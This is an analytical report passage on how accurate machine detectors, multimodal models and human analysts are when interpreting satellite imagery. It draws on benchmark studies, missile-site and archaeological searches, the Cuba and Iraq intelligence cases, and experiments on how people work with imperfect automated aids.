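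The result was very different when the models had to mark a described object in a satellite image. GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the six, with an average IoU of 26.4 percent. The other five scored between 11 and 20, and a specialised model scored 75.5. An average of 26 could mean the model covers about a quarter of every object, or marks a quarter of them perfectly and misses the rest. Either way, its marks would be of little use for choosing what to look at. Rasheed and colleagues found that letting the general-purpose model call on a specialised one could improve its marks substantially.

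The gap was smaller when the models only had to reason about satellite images in words. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, with 50 percent of answers correct, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 46 percent. The comparison score of 44 percent came from an earlier general-purpose model, so the test shows progress but not how well an imagery analyst would have done.

Other 2026 benchmarks found similar weaknesses. *OmniEarth* (2026) tested 19 models on 28 tasks and found limitations in fine detail, reasoning and robustness. *EarthSpatialBench* (2026) found limitations in judging distance, direction and how objects connect or overlap. This may be partly because overhead images contain many tiny objects packed close together, which *RICapBench* (2026) says makes them harder to tell apart, count and locate.

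A model may answer a question about an image correctly without using the image. For example, it could guess from its training data that a part of the Amazon has lost forest. *EarthRecord* (2026) checks for this by giving twelve models the same 238 questions about land change with and without the satellite record. An agency testing a model on a famous airbase would need a similar check, since the training data may include which aircraft the base usually holds.

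### The search for missile sites in China

Marcum and colleagues at the University of Missouri compared people searching satellite images by eye with people checking a detector's suggestions. The targets were surface-to-air missile sites, which typically have four to six launch pads arranged in a ring. The search area was about 94,000 square kilometres of south-east China. The researchers knew of 14 sites there, and the searchers found two more.

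Three students, with an average of 700 hours' experience with such images, searched the whole area by eye. The researchers trained a detector on 94 sites elsewhere in China and ran it over 19.7 million overlapping image tiles. It marked 9,278 of them, and software grouped these into 2,079 candidate sites for people to accept or reject. The candidates covered 0.15 percent of the area. Four novices and two more experienced people each reviewed the full list.

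| Method | Time per person | Sites found, out of 16 | False sites reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| By eye, three students | 42 to 77 hours | 15, 12, 14 | 0, 2, 0 |
| With the detector, four novices | 35 to 50 minutes | 15, 15, 11, 14 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| With the detector, two experienced reviewers | 27 and 59 minutes | 15, 15 | 0, 0 |

The novices with the detector were about as accurate as the students without it, with an F1 of 90 percent in both groups, and were 81 times faster. Together, the novices rejected five of the 60 real sites they saw and accepted only three of more than 8,000 false candidates. That acceptance rate is far below the 5 percent in the invented launcher example, probably because a ring of launch pads is large and distinctive. A lone launcher would be much easier to confuse with something else.

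Nobody using the detector found more than 15 of the 16 sites. The detector gave the sixteenth a score of 99.999 percent, but it marked only one tile there, and the grouping software discarded isolated marks as outliers. All three students searching by eye found that site, but each missed at least one of four sites in another part of the area, where all six people using the detector found all four. Any student and either experienced reviewer would together have found all 16, but this would have required a full search by eye.

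The study was small, and different people used each method, so some of the differences could be due to the individuals. Most participants were students, and one of the experienced reviewers was an author of the paper who had prepared the instructions. The 81-fold saving also excludes the time spent labelling examples and the computer time, which included about 23 hours to prepare and train the detector and 13 hours to run it. An agency that searches for the same thing every month would soon make up for that time, but one with a single urgent question might not.

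Detectors have since improved. The newer network that Cannaday and colleagues used on the same area produced about a sixth as many candidates without losing a site.

### The survey of ruins in Peru

Archaeologists made a similar comparison in the highlands of southern Peru. Trained teams had already searched the region through GeoPACHA, an online platform for recording Andean sites from satellite and aerial images, and about 95 percent of their grid squares contained nothing of interest. The archaeologists then trained a detector on 298 image tiles containing ruined buildings and ran it separately. The two surveys overlapped across about 3,000 square kilometres.

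| | Expert survey | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Real sites found | 742 | 768 |
| Real sites that the other survey missed | 289 | 315 |
| False sites | Very few, by the archaeologists' estimate | 716 |
| Share of the 1,057 known sites | 70% | 73% |

The detector found slightly more sites than the experts did, but almost half of its marks were wrong. Most of the wrong marks were on modern buildings, rocks and other natural features. Nearly a third of the 1,031 places that only the detector marked were real sites. That seems a good success rate for experts going back to check them, because a random grid square in this landscape is almost always empty.

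Both surveys probably missed more than the table suggests, because the 1,057 known sites include only those that at least one of them found. Comparing the surveys gives a better estimate. They had 453 sites in common, which is 59 percent of the detector's 768 and 61 percent of the experts' 742. If their errors were independent, the area would contain about 1,260 sites, of which about 200 escaped both. If the same ruins were hard for both to find, both figures would be higher. The archaeologists, however, expected very few unfound sites.

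The comparison is somewhat unfair to the experts. They used different images from the detector, and the archaeologists excluded 102 sites that were not visible in the detector's images but made no similar allowance for the experts. The experts also had a harder judgement to make, because many of the sites were farmsteads with both occupied and ruined buildings, and they had to decide whether any part looked abandoned. The archaeologists suspect that fatigue and uncertainty about abandonment explain some of the experts' misses.

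No one in this study searched with the detector's marks on the screen, so the result shows only what two separate searches can find in total.

### When the images are unfamiliar

Domain shift could affect any of these results, but the size of the effect varies greatly. Marcum and colleagues trained one version of the missile-site detector on colour images only, and its accuracy fell only slightly, from 96.6 percent on colour images to 96.1 percent on black and white ones, presumably because the layout of the launch pads matters more than their colour. A detector that recognises crops or camouflage paint would probably lose much more accuracy.

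Regional differences may matter more. A version of the missile-site detector trained on sites around the world was 96.4 percent accurate, while one trained only on Chinese sites was 98.2 percent accurate with less than a twentieth as many training examples. Marcum and colleagues conclude that training for a particular country may work better when sites look different from place to place. However, they tested the worldwide version on sites from everywhere and the Chinese version only on Chinese sites, and the Chinese sites may be easier to identify. Running both versions on the same Chinese images would have been a better test.

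Gupta and colleagues tested SIREN on three disasters that were not in its training data. Its error in counting destroyed buildings was 44 percent lower than that of the best competing model after Hurricane Ian, 36 percent lower after the Eaton fire and 8 percent lower after the Palisades fire. These figures compare SIREN with models tested on the same unfamiliar images, and do not measure how much its own accuracy fell on them. Cioppa and colleagues still consider new disasters and regions an unsolved problem for the field.

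Differences in image resolution can leave some ground unsearched. Marcum and colleagues trained their detector on images with one-metre pixels, so they did not run it on the 5,120 square kilometres where only coarser images were available. That area happened to contain none of the known sites. In an operational search, someone would have to tell the user that the area was unsearched, because it would otherwise look the same on screen as ground where the detector had found nothing.

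The angle of view, the season and the weather also change the image. A satellite viewing from a low angle records the walls of buildings but misses what stands behind them. Snow covers the edges of roads and pads, summer leaves hide vehicles that would be obvious in winter, and haze reduces contrast. Radar is less sensitive to weather, but Chen and colleagues note that models often transfer poorly between radar sensors, regions and acquisition conditions. A single accuracy figure averages over the conditions in the test set, so a detector tested mostly on clear summer images could score highly and still be unreliable in winter.

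The usual remedy is to retrain on labelled images from the new setting, but labelling and training take time. When Gupta and colleagues trained SIREN's damage classifiers on 25 labelled scenes, its average error was 7.2 buildings. The error fell to 4.0 with 400 scenes and to 2.9 with all 4,627. Trajectory Magazine's *Actionable Automation* reported in 2018 that annotators had needed about 24 days to outline some 300,000 buildings for a public competition, and that training the winning model took another week on one processor. Hardware is faster now, but people still have to supply reliable labels, and in the first days of a war or disaster there may be few images to label.

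### Camouflage and decoys

Camouflage and decoys are a deliberate form of domain shift. Camouflage makes a target look more like its surroundings, which lowers recall. A decoy has some of the features that the detector uses to identify a target, which lowers precision. The effect depends on whether the training images included anything similar, and on whether the deception also works on other kinds of sensor. A decoy that looks right in a photograph may have the wrong temperature or radar echo.

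Benchmarks such as DOTA provide little evidence of how well automated analysis finds things people are trying to hide, because they test it on objects such as swimming pools and harbours. Even the missile-site search was a relatively easy case. Crews may move the launchers to another site or store them in a nearby building, so the researchers counted a site as valid even if its pads were empty. The detector therefore learned to find the pads, which are hard to move or hide. Its success is not evidence that it could find launchers that had left the pads.

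An opponent can also learn which features reveal its vehicles to a detector and change them. The accuracy measured beforehand then no longer applies. Testers can try a detector on known forms of concealment, but they cannot test it on deceptions that the opponent has not yet used.

### From a test score to an error rate in use

Errors are particularly hard to predict from a benchmark when targets are rare. Cannaday and colleagues calculate that a detector with 99 percent accuracy would make 88,000 errors over 10,000 square kilometres, because the scan divides the area into millions of overlapping tiles. This assumes the error rate stays the same outside the test, but it could be lower or higher. The Chinese test set for the missile-site detector had only 376 empty tiles, and the detector falsely marked about 0.3 percent of them, or roughly one tile. At that rate, a scan of 19.7 million tiles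 would produce more than 50,000 false marks. The real scan used a stricter threshold and made 9,278 marks in total. A test with 376 empty tiles is too small to measure the low false-alarm rates that a wide search requires.

Recall is just as uncertain when there are few targets to find. A detector that finds 15 of 16 sites has a measured recall of 94 percent, but its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to nearly 100 percent. More searches in the same area would not narrow this range much, because they would test the detector on the same 16 sites.

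The choice of test images can also exclude difficult cases. Marcum and colleagues started with 2,570 valid missile sites around the world but dropped 361 because the launch pads did not fit inside the detector's input window. This was sensible for building a training set, but it means that the accuracy figures do not cover one site in seven. An analyst who did not know about the restriction would not realise that large sites might be missing.

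Outsiders cannot check how well classified systems perform, because they cannot see the images, the targets or the results. A government detector may do better than the public ones, since its developers can use sharper images and more examples of military equipment, but it may also face harder targets. Even public research on radar is difficult to check. Chen and colleagues point out that some models with high reported scores come without the training data, code or weights needed to reproduce them. Cioppa and colleagues discuss private tests as a way to build trust between developers and users. An agency could use one to measure a detector on its own images without releasing them, although the public would still have to trust the agency's account of the result.

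Most benchmarks score a detector's output against human-drawn labels, counting those labels as correct even though annotators sometimes disagree. They do not measure how people use that output. Cannaday and colleagues warn that large numbers of false marks can tire analysts and turn them against the software, an effect that average precision does not capture. People also get different results from the same marks. The four novices in the missile-site search reviewed identical candidates, and one found 11 sites while two others found 15.

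## How accurate human interpreters are, and what they infer

Human interpreters also make errors, but published error rates for them are scarcer than for detectors. In the searches for missile sites in China and ruins in Peru, researchers could count the sites people missed because they could establish which sites were real. But in much imagery work nobody knows the right answer, so researchers often check instead whether two people looking at the same place reach the same conclusion, which is a weaker test.

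### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement between two people is the share of cases on which they give the same answer, but it overstates how well they agree when one answer is very common. Suppose two analysts examine the same 100 buildings and each marks 10 as damaged, with only five in common. They agree on 90 buildings, but each marks only half of the buildings the other marks as damaged.

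Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the two agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same number of each label but assigned them at random. For the two analysts, chance agreement is (0.1 × 0.1) + (0.9 × 0.9), or 0.82, so kappa is 0.08 ÷ 0.18, or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Values above 0.6 usually count as acceptable and values above 0.8 as strong. A related statistic, Fleiss' kappa, measures agreement among more than two analysts.

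Analysts can have a high kappa and still be wrong, because kappa measures only how much they agree. Two analysts who had both learned to identify covered crates as trucks, for example, could agree perfectly and be wrong about every crate.

### The same buildings from a drone and a satellite

Disasters provide some of the best evidence on agreement, because drones and satellites often photograph the same buildings within days. Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Now you see it, Now you don't*, compared damage grades for 15,814 buildings in areas hit by Hurricanes Ian, Michael and Harvey. People had graded each building from both drone images (2 to 5 centimetres per pixel) and satellite images (30 to 80 centimetres per pixel). The grades were no damage, minor damage, major damage and destroyed, with another label for outlines that contained no building. The people grading the satellite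 images never saw the drone images or the drone grades.

When Manzini and colleagues used the satellite image taken closest in time to the drone image, the satellite and drone grades differed for 32 percent of buildings. Even when they used whichever satellite view best matched the drone grade, 29 percent differed. These rates don't correct for chance agreement, so kappa would be lower than the raw agreement. For example, if chance alone would produce 40 percent agreement, the 68 percent agreement in the first comparison would give a kappa of about 0.47.

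The satellite grades generally showed less damage than the drone images did. Of the buildings with minor damage in the drone images, more got a satellite grade of "no damage" than "minor damage". Of those with major damage, more than twice as many got "no damage" or "minor damage" as got "major damage". The totals for destroyed buildings were about the same. A hole in a roof may be harder to see in a satellite image than a flattened house.

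Resolution is probably the main reason for the gap, though different people also graded the two sets. Grades from different satellite views of the same building differed only 7.4 percent of the time. That figure overstates the graders' consistency, because a committee looked at all the satellite views of each building together before settling the grades. The committee changed 23.9 percent of the grades, even though an earlier review had edited or rejected 41 percent of the image tiles. Emergency maps based on one person's first look would presumably be less consistent.

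Nobody compared either set of grades with an inspection on the ground, so the study can't show which was more accurate. Flood damage may be invisible from any height. Manzini and colleagues knew of no study that had compared people's readings of overhead images with ground inspections. They cite a warning from Lake Charles, Louisiana, where people misread drone images after Hurricane Laura and their mistakes led to repairable houses being demolished.

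Some disagreement comes from the categories. Emergency mappers often use the label "possibly damaged", which, as Cioppa and colleagues point out, records uncertainty rather than a physical state. A mapper may choose it because there is debris beside a building or the house next door has collapsed, so two careful people could see the same things and still choose different labels. Mappers who are short of time also sometimes overlook parts of an area, and a user of the finished map may not be able to tell those parts from undamaged ground.

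Tests of damage models treat such labels as correct, yet people looking at two kinds of image disagree on 29 percent of buildings. Manzini and colleagues therefore question the value of a 10 percent gain in a model's agreement with the labels.

### The interpretability scale

Imagery analysts use a standard scale, the National Imagery Interpretability Rating Scale (NIIRS), to describe how much they can expect to get from an image. The scale dates from the early 1970s and runs from 0 to 9, and each level is defined by tasks that an analyst should just be able to do. According to *National imagery interpretability rating scales (NIIRS)* (1997), its designers wanted a better measure than resolution, which did not predict an image's usefulness well enough on its own.

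The table gives examples from versions of the scale for different types of sensor, as listed in *National Image Interpretability Rating Scales*, a page of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

| Level | Ground resolution | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5–9 m | Identify an SA-5 air-defence missile site from its roads and layout |
| 4 | 1.2–2.5 m | Detect individual vehicles in a row at a known vehicle park |
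| 5 | 0.75–1.2 m | Identify deployed missile systems, such as the Scud, by type |
| 6 | 0.4–0.75 m | Identify the spare tyre on a medium-sized truck |
| 7 | 0.2–0.4 m | Tell tanks from three-dimensional decoys |
| 9 | Under 0.1 m | Identify the registration number on a truck |

An analyst rates an image by judging which of these tasks it would allow. If the image contains no trucks, the analyst has to imagine one and guess whether the spare tyre would be visible. The IRARS Committee's *Civil NIIRS Reference Guide* acknowledges that this is subjective and that two analysts will occasionally give the same image different ratings. An appendix advises analysts to give little weight to differences of 0.1 or 0.2 of a level.

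A NIIRS rating indicates what an analyst should just be able to identify in an image, such as a spare tyre, but not how often they would get it wrong. Clark and Clark (2019), in *Deriving a Quantitative Relationship Between Resolution and Human Classification Error*, found no existing method that linked resolution to human error, so they set out to measure the link by asking people to read handwritten digits shrunk to between 1 and 28 pixels wide. Almost everyone is an expert at reading digits, so the results may not apply to identifying objects such as missile launchers. The Johnson criteria are closer to what an analyst would need because they tie a given sharpness to a success rate of one half.

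Several NIIRS tasks also assume that the analyst already knows something about the place. At level 4, the vehicles are in a "known" vehicle park. At level 5, an analyst should be able to tell a mobile missile launcher from its support vans in a known base, if nothing is camouflaged. The same shapes beside an unfamiliar road might be much harder to identify.

### What experience adds

Experience with aerial images helps people recognise scenes from above, but it doesn't seem to change which scenes they find difficult. Skog, Schofield and Meese (2025), in *Performance and confusion effects for gist perception of scenes*, tested 14 surveyors from Ordnance Survey, Britain's national mapping agency, and 14 novices. Participants saw each scene for a tenth of a second, then chose from 14 labels, such as river, parking lot and industrial buildings. The surveyors were significantly better than the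 novices on aerial views but not on views from the ground. The novices got 46 percent of the aerial views right, when guessing would give about 7 percent. Both groups tended to struggle with the same categories, so a second expert may well misjudge the same images as the first.

Analysts normally have much longer to look. In *Visual expertise for aerial- and ground-views of houses* (2025), the same researchers asked 12 surveyors and 12 novices whether a street-level photograph and an aerial one showed the same house, without limiting them to a brief look. The surveyors answered more slowly and carefully than the novices, but they also did so when comparing mirror-reversed letters, which suggests that they were more diligent in general rather than better at matching views.

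Surveyors seem to judge depth differently from novices. Skog and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants had to tell hedges from ditches in simulated aerial views. The surveyors relied more on stereo vision and the novices more on light and shade. But even experienced surveyors find it hard to explain what they do, according to *Classification images for aerial images capture visual expertise for binocular disparity*. This makes the skill hard to teach, and could make an analyst's identification hard for others to check.

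### Rare targets and tired analysts

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a well-known experiment in which participants missed 7 percent of targets when targets appeared in half the trials, and 30 percent when they appeared in 1 percent of trials. At a 30 percent miss rate, a person searching for the ten launchers among 10,000 tiles would find about seven, compared with about nine at a 7 percent miss rate.

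Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to see what changes when targets are rare. Rarity had no significant effect on sensitivity (d′), so people could tell targets from other things about as well as when targets were more common. But they demanded much stronger evidence before reporting a target, shifting their threshold by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. They may also miss rare targets because they give up the search sooner.

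As with a detector, a stricter threshold makes sense for an interpreter when targets are rare, unless misses are much worse than false alarms. Professional searchers such as radiologists and airport screeners also show the low-prevalence effect, and Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between them and novices. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that the effect has been hard to reduce.

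Imagery analysts might show a smaller effect than these experiments suggest. The pooled studies used medical scans, baggage, everyday objects, shapes and letters, and few of them tested targets rarer than one in a hundred. The smaller studies also tended to report larger shifts. An analyst who misses a launcher may never learn of the error, and participants who got no feedback shifted their thresholds less than those who were told after every trial whether they had been right.

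In some experiments where participants sorted items into categories without feedback, they began to accept more doubtful cases into a category as it became scarce. An analyst who has spent a week looking at empty forest might similarly start to mistake piles of logs for launchers, or might instead overlook a real launcher. The laboratory evidence doesn't settle which is more likely.

There is less evidence about fatigue, which the archaeologists in Peru suspected but did not measure. Laboratory studies since the 1940s have generally found that people watching for rare signals miss more of them as a session goes on, often within the first half hour. The signals in these studies usually vanish after a moment, whereas an analyst with a still image can take a break and look again. Monitoring live drone video is much more like the laboratory task.

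### Spotting fabricated images

Analysts may also have to decide whether an image is genuine. In December 2025 an AI-generated picture of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster, England, appeared on social media after a minor earthquake. Network Rail stopped trains until it had inspected the bridge, delaying 32 services.

*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) reports this case and an experiment with 32 US government intelligence analysts. The analysts looked at photographs of people, half of them AI-generated, and decided which were real, with no time limit. They were right 72 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Members of the public had scored about 75 percent on a larger collection that included these images. The comparison is rough because the two groups saw different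 selections, but it does not suggest that the analysts had an advantage.

The analysts then had 30 minutes of training on the typical flaws of AI-generated images, such as malformed hands, waxy skin, garbled text and inconsistent shadows. Their accuracy rose by 9 percentage points, to about 82 percent, although the true gain could plausibly be from 3 to 15 points. Each photograph appeared before training for some analysts and after it for others, so the gain was not due to an easier second set.

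Most of the improvement was on real images. Before training, the analysts recognised 78 percent of the fakes but mistook about a third of the real images for fakes. Training raised accuracy on real images by 14 percentage points. The 4-point gain on fakes could have been due to chance. The second test immediately followed the training, so the study did not measure how long the benefit lasts.

The false rejections would matter more in ordinary work, where fakes are presumably much less common. If one photograph in a hundred were fake and the analysts made errors at the same rates as before training, only about 2 percent of the photographs they called fake would actually be fake. With their error rates after training, the figure would be about 4 percent. Analysts might become less suspicious if they knew that fakes were rare, but they would then miss more of them.

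Satellite scenes are very different from photographs of people, and public tests of how well people detect fabricated satellite images are hard to find. Much of the training would be of little use on satellite images, because the largest gains were on portraits, where waxy skin and similar flaws are easy to see. Looking for inconsistent shadows or impossible road layouts might still help. An analyst could also check where the file came from and whether another satellite had recorded the same thing. Neither check depends on spotting flaws in the image. Network Rail settled the question in Lancaster in a similar way, by inspecting the bridge.

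### Cuba, 1962

Interpreters can also use knowledge from outside an image to identify objects that would otherwise be hard to interpret. In August 1962 American U-2 spy planes photographed Soviet air-defence missile sites in Cuba. Interpreters recognised the sites partly by their layout of six launchers around a central radar, which they knew from sites in the Soviet Union. This kind of recognition is a standard task in NIIRS, and the SA-5 example that FAS lists at level 2 relies on it.

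Reports from people on the island about very long missiles then drew attention to an area near San Cristóbal, in western Cuba. A U-2 photographed it on 14 October, and the next day interpreters at the National Photographic Interpretation Center found long objects under canvas. When President Kennedy asked how they knew these were medium-range missiles, Arthur Lundahl, the centre's director, said they could tell from the length.

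The objects measured about 67 feet. American intelligence knew of one Soviet missile 68 feet long with a range of 630 miles, and another 73 feet long with a range of 1,100 miles. Analysts could not tell whether the missiles in the photograph had their nose cones on, so the length did not at first settle which type they were. The length was useful only because analysts could compare it with information from other sources, including photographs of parades in Moscow and documents from a Soviet officer, Oleg Penkovsky. The president's brother Robert later wrote that the site had looked to him like a field cleared for a farm or the basement of a house.

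Prior knowledge also misled the interpreters. They had photographs of a bunker at Bejucal where Soviet troops were storing nuclear warheads, but they expected a warhead storage site to be heavily guarded and have several security fences. Bejucal had a single fence, so they discounted it.

### Iraq, 2002 and 2003

Forty years later, American analysts drew a similar inference from vehicles and were wrong. In the late 1980s and during the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had regularly used a distinctive tanker, the Samarra-type truck, when it moved chemical weapons. In the spring of 2002, analysts saw such trucks in satellite images of suspect sites, along with other activity they associated with chemical weapons, and concluded that Iraq was moving chemical munitions again. That October, the CIA report *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002) stated that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons".

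The analysts' belief that Iraq had restarted production depended on a chain of inferences:

1. The trucks showed that the shipments contained chemical weapons.
2. The number of shipments showed that Iraq had already sent these weapons to its forces.
3. Sending them to its forces showed that Iraq had added to its stockpile in the past year.
4. Adding to the stockpile showed that production had restarted.

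Confidence should fall at each step of such a chain. If each inference has an 80 percent chance of being right when the one before it is right, the chance that all four are right is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. The analysts did not lower their confidence in this way, so their conclusion about production sounded much firmer than it was.

The first step turned out to be wrong. After the war, NGA re-examined its images of Al Musayyib Barracks, which had seemed to show some of the strongest signs of chemical weapons. This time it also had results from ground inspections and interviews with the site's former commanders, and it concluded that the activity had been ordinary maintenance and logistics. Tanker trucks can also carry water or support firefighting, and the analysts had not given enough weight to such explanations.

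In signal detection terms, the analysts knew that the trucks were common where Iraq had chemical weapons, but not how common they were elsewhere. Suppose the trucks appeared at 90 percent of depots with chemical weapons and 60 percent of depots without them. The likelihood ratio would be only 1.5, so seeing a truck would only slightly raise the odds that a depot held chemical weapons. If the trucks appeared at 1 percent of the other depots, the ratio would be 90 and seeing one would be strong evidence.

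Another problem with the apparent increase in shipments was that satellites were taking more images. American collection of images related to Iraq's suspected weapons more than doubled in 2001 and 2002, and a major expansion began in March 2002, the same month analysts began to notice more activity. Not all the analysts knew that collection had increased. If trucks visit a depot on one day in ten, 20 images a year will show them about twice and 60 images will show them about six times. Dividing the number of sightings by the number of images would show that the rate had not changed. This would not help with a site that satellites had rarely photographed before, such as Al Musayyib, because there was no earlier rate for comparison.

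Other intelligence did little to correct the mistake. Analysts had few human sources on the chemical programme, and several were unreliable. One, a chemist who had defected, claimed that Iraq had built a combined nuclear, biological and chemical weapon. Analysts recognised this as absurd but accepted other parts of his account, and the CIA later judged him a fabricator. Only a handful of the more than two dozen reports from intercepted communications contained anything usable.

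### Inferences that need outside context

An image can show a truck, its size and its position, but usually not what is inside it. Judging function or intent also tends to need other evidence. NGA has cautioned that imagery alone can neither prove nor disprove a connection with chemical weapons. Even good context can go out of date, because a building's use can change while its roof stays the same. This may have happened with the misread school compound at Minab in Iran.

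People can bring that context to an image, but this doesn't make them reliable. In Cuba, the interpreters' knowledge of Soviet practice helped them identify the missiles but also led them to dismiss the warhead store. In Iraq, the analysts' knowledge of past shipments was accurate, but relying on it led them to the wrong answer. These two cases can't be used to estimate an error rate, because they are famous for their consequences and thousands of routine judgements have never been publicised.

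Measuring such a rate would be possible but difficult. An agency could give analysts old images and reports about sites whose purpose later became known, ask for probabilities, and score the answers. The test would need to include many innocent sites, because otherwise analysts who suspected everything would do well. It would also have to exclude famous sites, where analysts might remember the answer. Many other sites could not be used because nobody ever found out for certain what they were for.

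Newer models attempt some of the same inferences, such as what a building is for, and they could make the same mistakes as people. A model trained on images of Iraq from the 1980s might also learn to treat Samarra-type trucks as a sign of chemical weapons, and giving it written intelligence would not help if the reports came from a fabricator. Software is better suited to catching the error of mistaking more frequent imaging for increased activity, since it can easily adjust the number of sightings for the number of images if it has the collection records.

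## Search experiments with an imperfect automated aid

Working from a detector's marks is a different task from reading the whole image. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, has run some of the most detailed public experiments on how people work from such marks. It does research for nuclear safeguards, which are checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material or hiding nuclear facilities. Safeguards staff look through satellite images, surveillance footage and public photographs, and developers are building detectors to help them. The Sandia researchers studied how a detector's errors affect people's accuracy.

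### A T among Ls

Most of the experiments used a standard search task from psychology. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) describes five of them. Each image had ten grey letters on a cloudy background, turned in various directions. In 60 percent of the images, one letter was a T with a centred crossbar. All the other letters were "Ls", which looked like Ts with the crossbar off centre. Each participant looked at 120 images, decided whether each one contained a T, and never learned whether they had been right.

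In four of the five experiments, a blue box marked a letter as a T. The researchers presented the boxes as the output of a machine learning algorithm but placed them themselves, so that they could set exactly how often the aid was wrong and keep the images equally difficult. They warned participants that the boxes might not always be accurate. The aid could box an L in an image without a T, leave a T unmarked, or box an L when the T was somewhere else in the image.

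| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Participants in the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing (no aid) | 37 |
| 2 | The aid's accuracy, from 50% to 95% | 208 |
| 3 | The type of error the aid made | 587 |
| 4 | Which images the instructions called most important | 303 |
| 5 | Which of the aid's errors the instructions warned about | 300 |

The participants were online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who earned two dollars each. Only Experiment 2 required the site's "master" qualification, which is given to workers with a long record of good work, and this requirement made a large difference.

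### Overall accuracy

Without an aid, participants were right on 79 percent of images according to *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, by Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, and 80.2 percent according to Matzen and colleagues. Most of the errors were missed Ts, since participants found only about 74 percent of them.

The next table compares the aided scores with the score someone would get by answering "T present" whenever there is a box, without looking at the letters. That score can be calculated from the number of images of each kind. It is higher than the aid's accuracy because "T present" is still correct when the box is on an L but the image has a T elsewhere.

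| Aid's accuracy | Following every box | Master workers (Experiment 2) | Ordinary workers (Experiment 4, standard instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 87% | – |
| 60% | 73% | 88% | – |
| 70% | 80% | 91% | 83% |
| 80% | 87% | 93% | 87% |
| 90% | 93% | 96% | 92% |
| 95% | 97% | 97% | – |

Even the aid that was right only half the time seems to have helped. It correctly marked 32 of the 72 Ts and put 40 boxes on Ls, so its precision and recall were both 44 percent. That is poor for a detector, but the participants who used it were right on almost 99 percent of the images where it was right. A correct box spares the person a search they might have failed, and they lose only a moment on a wrong box if they check it.

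The size of the benefit is less certain. Only master workers used the 50 and 60 percent aids, while the unaided group were ordinary workers, so some of the rise from 80 to 87 percent could be due to better participants. Ordinary workers with a 70 percent aid scored 83 percent, only slightly more than the unaided group. But this comparison may understate how much the aid helped ordinary workers, because the researchers excluded anyone who scored below 60 percent. That removed many people who had answered at random without an aid, whereas someone equally careless who followed a 70 percent aid would score 80 percent and stay in the analysis.

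The ordinary workers in the last column did about as well as someone who followed every box without looking. They corrected some of the aid's errors but made about as many of their own. The master workers improved a lot on a weak aid but hardly at all on the 95 percent one. An agency that measured only the combined accuracy of analysts and software could therefore record 97 percent accuracy even if the analysts had stopped checking the software.

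### Which of the aid's errors people caught

The next table shows what share of the aid's errors people corrected. It gives separate figures for false boxes in images without a T and for Ts that the aid left unmarked.

| | Aid 70% accurate | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False boxes rejected** | | | |
| Master workers | 94% | 97% | 89% |
| Ordinary workers, aid makes only this error | 78% | 74% | 64% |
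| Ordinary workers, mixed errors | 41% | 33% | 55% |
| **Unmarked Ts found** | | | |
| Master workers | 66% | 67% | 52% |
| Ordinary workers, aid makes only this error | 48% | 43% | 37% |
| Ordinary workers, mixed errors | 28% | 20% | 30% |

In every row, people caught more false boxes than unmarked Ts. Across the conditions of Experiments 3 to 5, ordinary workers found between 19 and 51 percent of the Ts that the aid missed, while people with no aid found about 74 percent. Even the master workers found a smaller share of the unmarked Ts than the unaided ordinary workers found of all Ts, which is hard to explain except as an effect of the aid.

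The earlier calculation about second readers assumed that an analyst who sees the detector's marks before searching finds 30 percent of the targets the detector missed. Many of these volunteers found close to that share.

Gastelum and colleagues also conclude that people catch a smaller share of the aid's errors as it becomes more accurate, but the evidence for this is more mixed. Master workers rejected significantly fewer false boxes from the 95 percent aid than from the 50 percent one. When two thirds of the aid's errors were unmarked Ts, ordinary workers found 46 percent of those Ts with the 70 percent aid and 26 percent with the 90 percent aid. But when two thirds of the errors were false boxes, workers rejected 58 percent of them with the 70 percent aid and 89 percent with the 90 percent aid. In the lists where the aid made only one kind of error, the decline could have been due to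 chance.

A better aid can also leave fewer errors in the final answers even if people catch a smaller share of the aid's mistakes. With the 70 percent aid, each master worker had 12 unmarked Ts to find and missed about four. With the 90 percent aid, each had four to find and missed about two.

Participants differed widely, which the averages don't show. In the lists where every error was a false box, most participants rejected all or nearly all of the false boxes, but a few accepted nearly every one. Five people did so with the 70 percent aid and 11 with the 90 percent aid, out of roughly 30 in each group. A more accurate aid may therefore lead a few more people to stop checking altogether, rather than make everyone slightly less careful.

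### Why unmarked targets are harder to catch

To check a false box, a person looks at the letter inside it, decides whether the crossbar is centred, and answers. The box marks where to look, and there is only one letter to judge.

An image without a box takes much more work to search. The person has to examine each letter, reject it and remember which ones they have already checked. They can stop early only if they find a T. If the image contains no T, they have to look at all ten letters to be sure, and they have no way of knowing whether they looked at each one carefully enough. An analyst searching an unmarked satellite image has the same problem, with far more than ten objects to check.

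The response times fit this explanation. Participants who accepted a false box answered faster than those who rejected it, so they probably hadn't examined the letter. When a T was unmarked, participants who missed it usually spent about as long on the image as those who found it. Many of them had therefore searched and failed. But in the unaided experiment, participants who missed a T spent significantly longer than those who found one. Participants with an aid may have searched the blank images but given up sooner.

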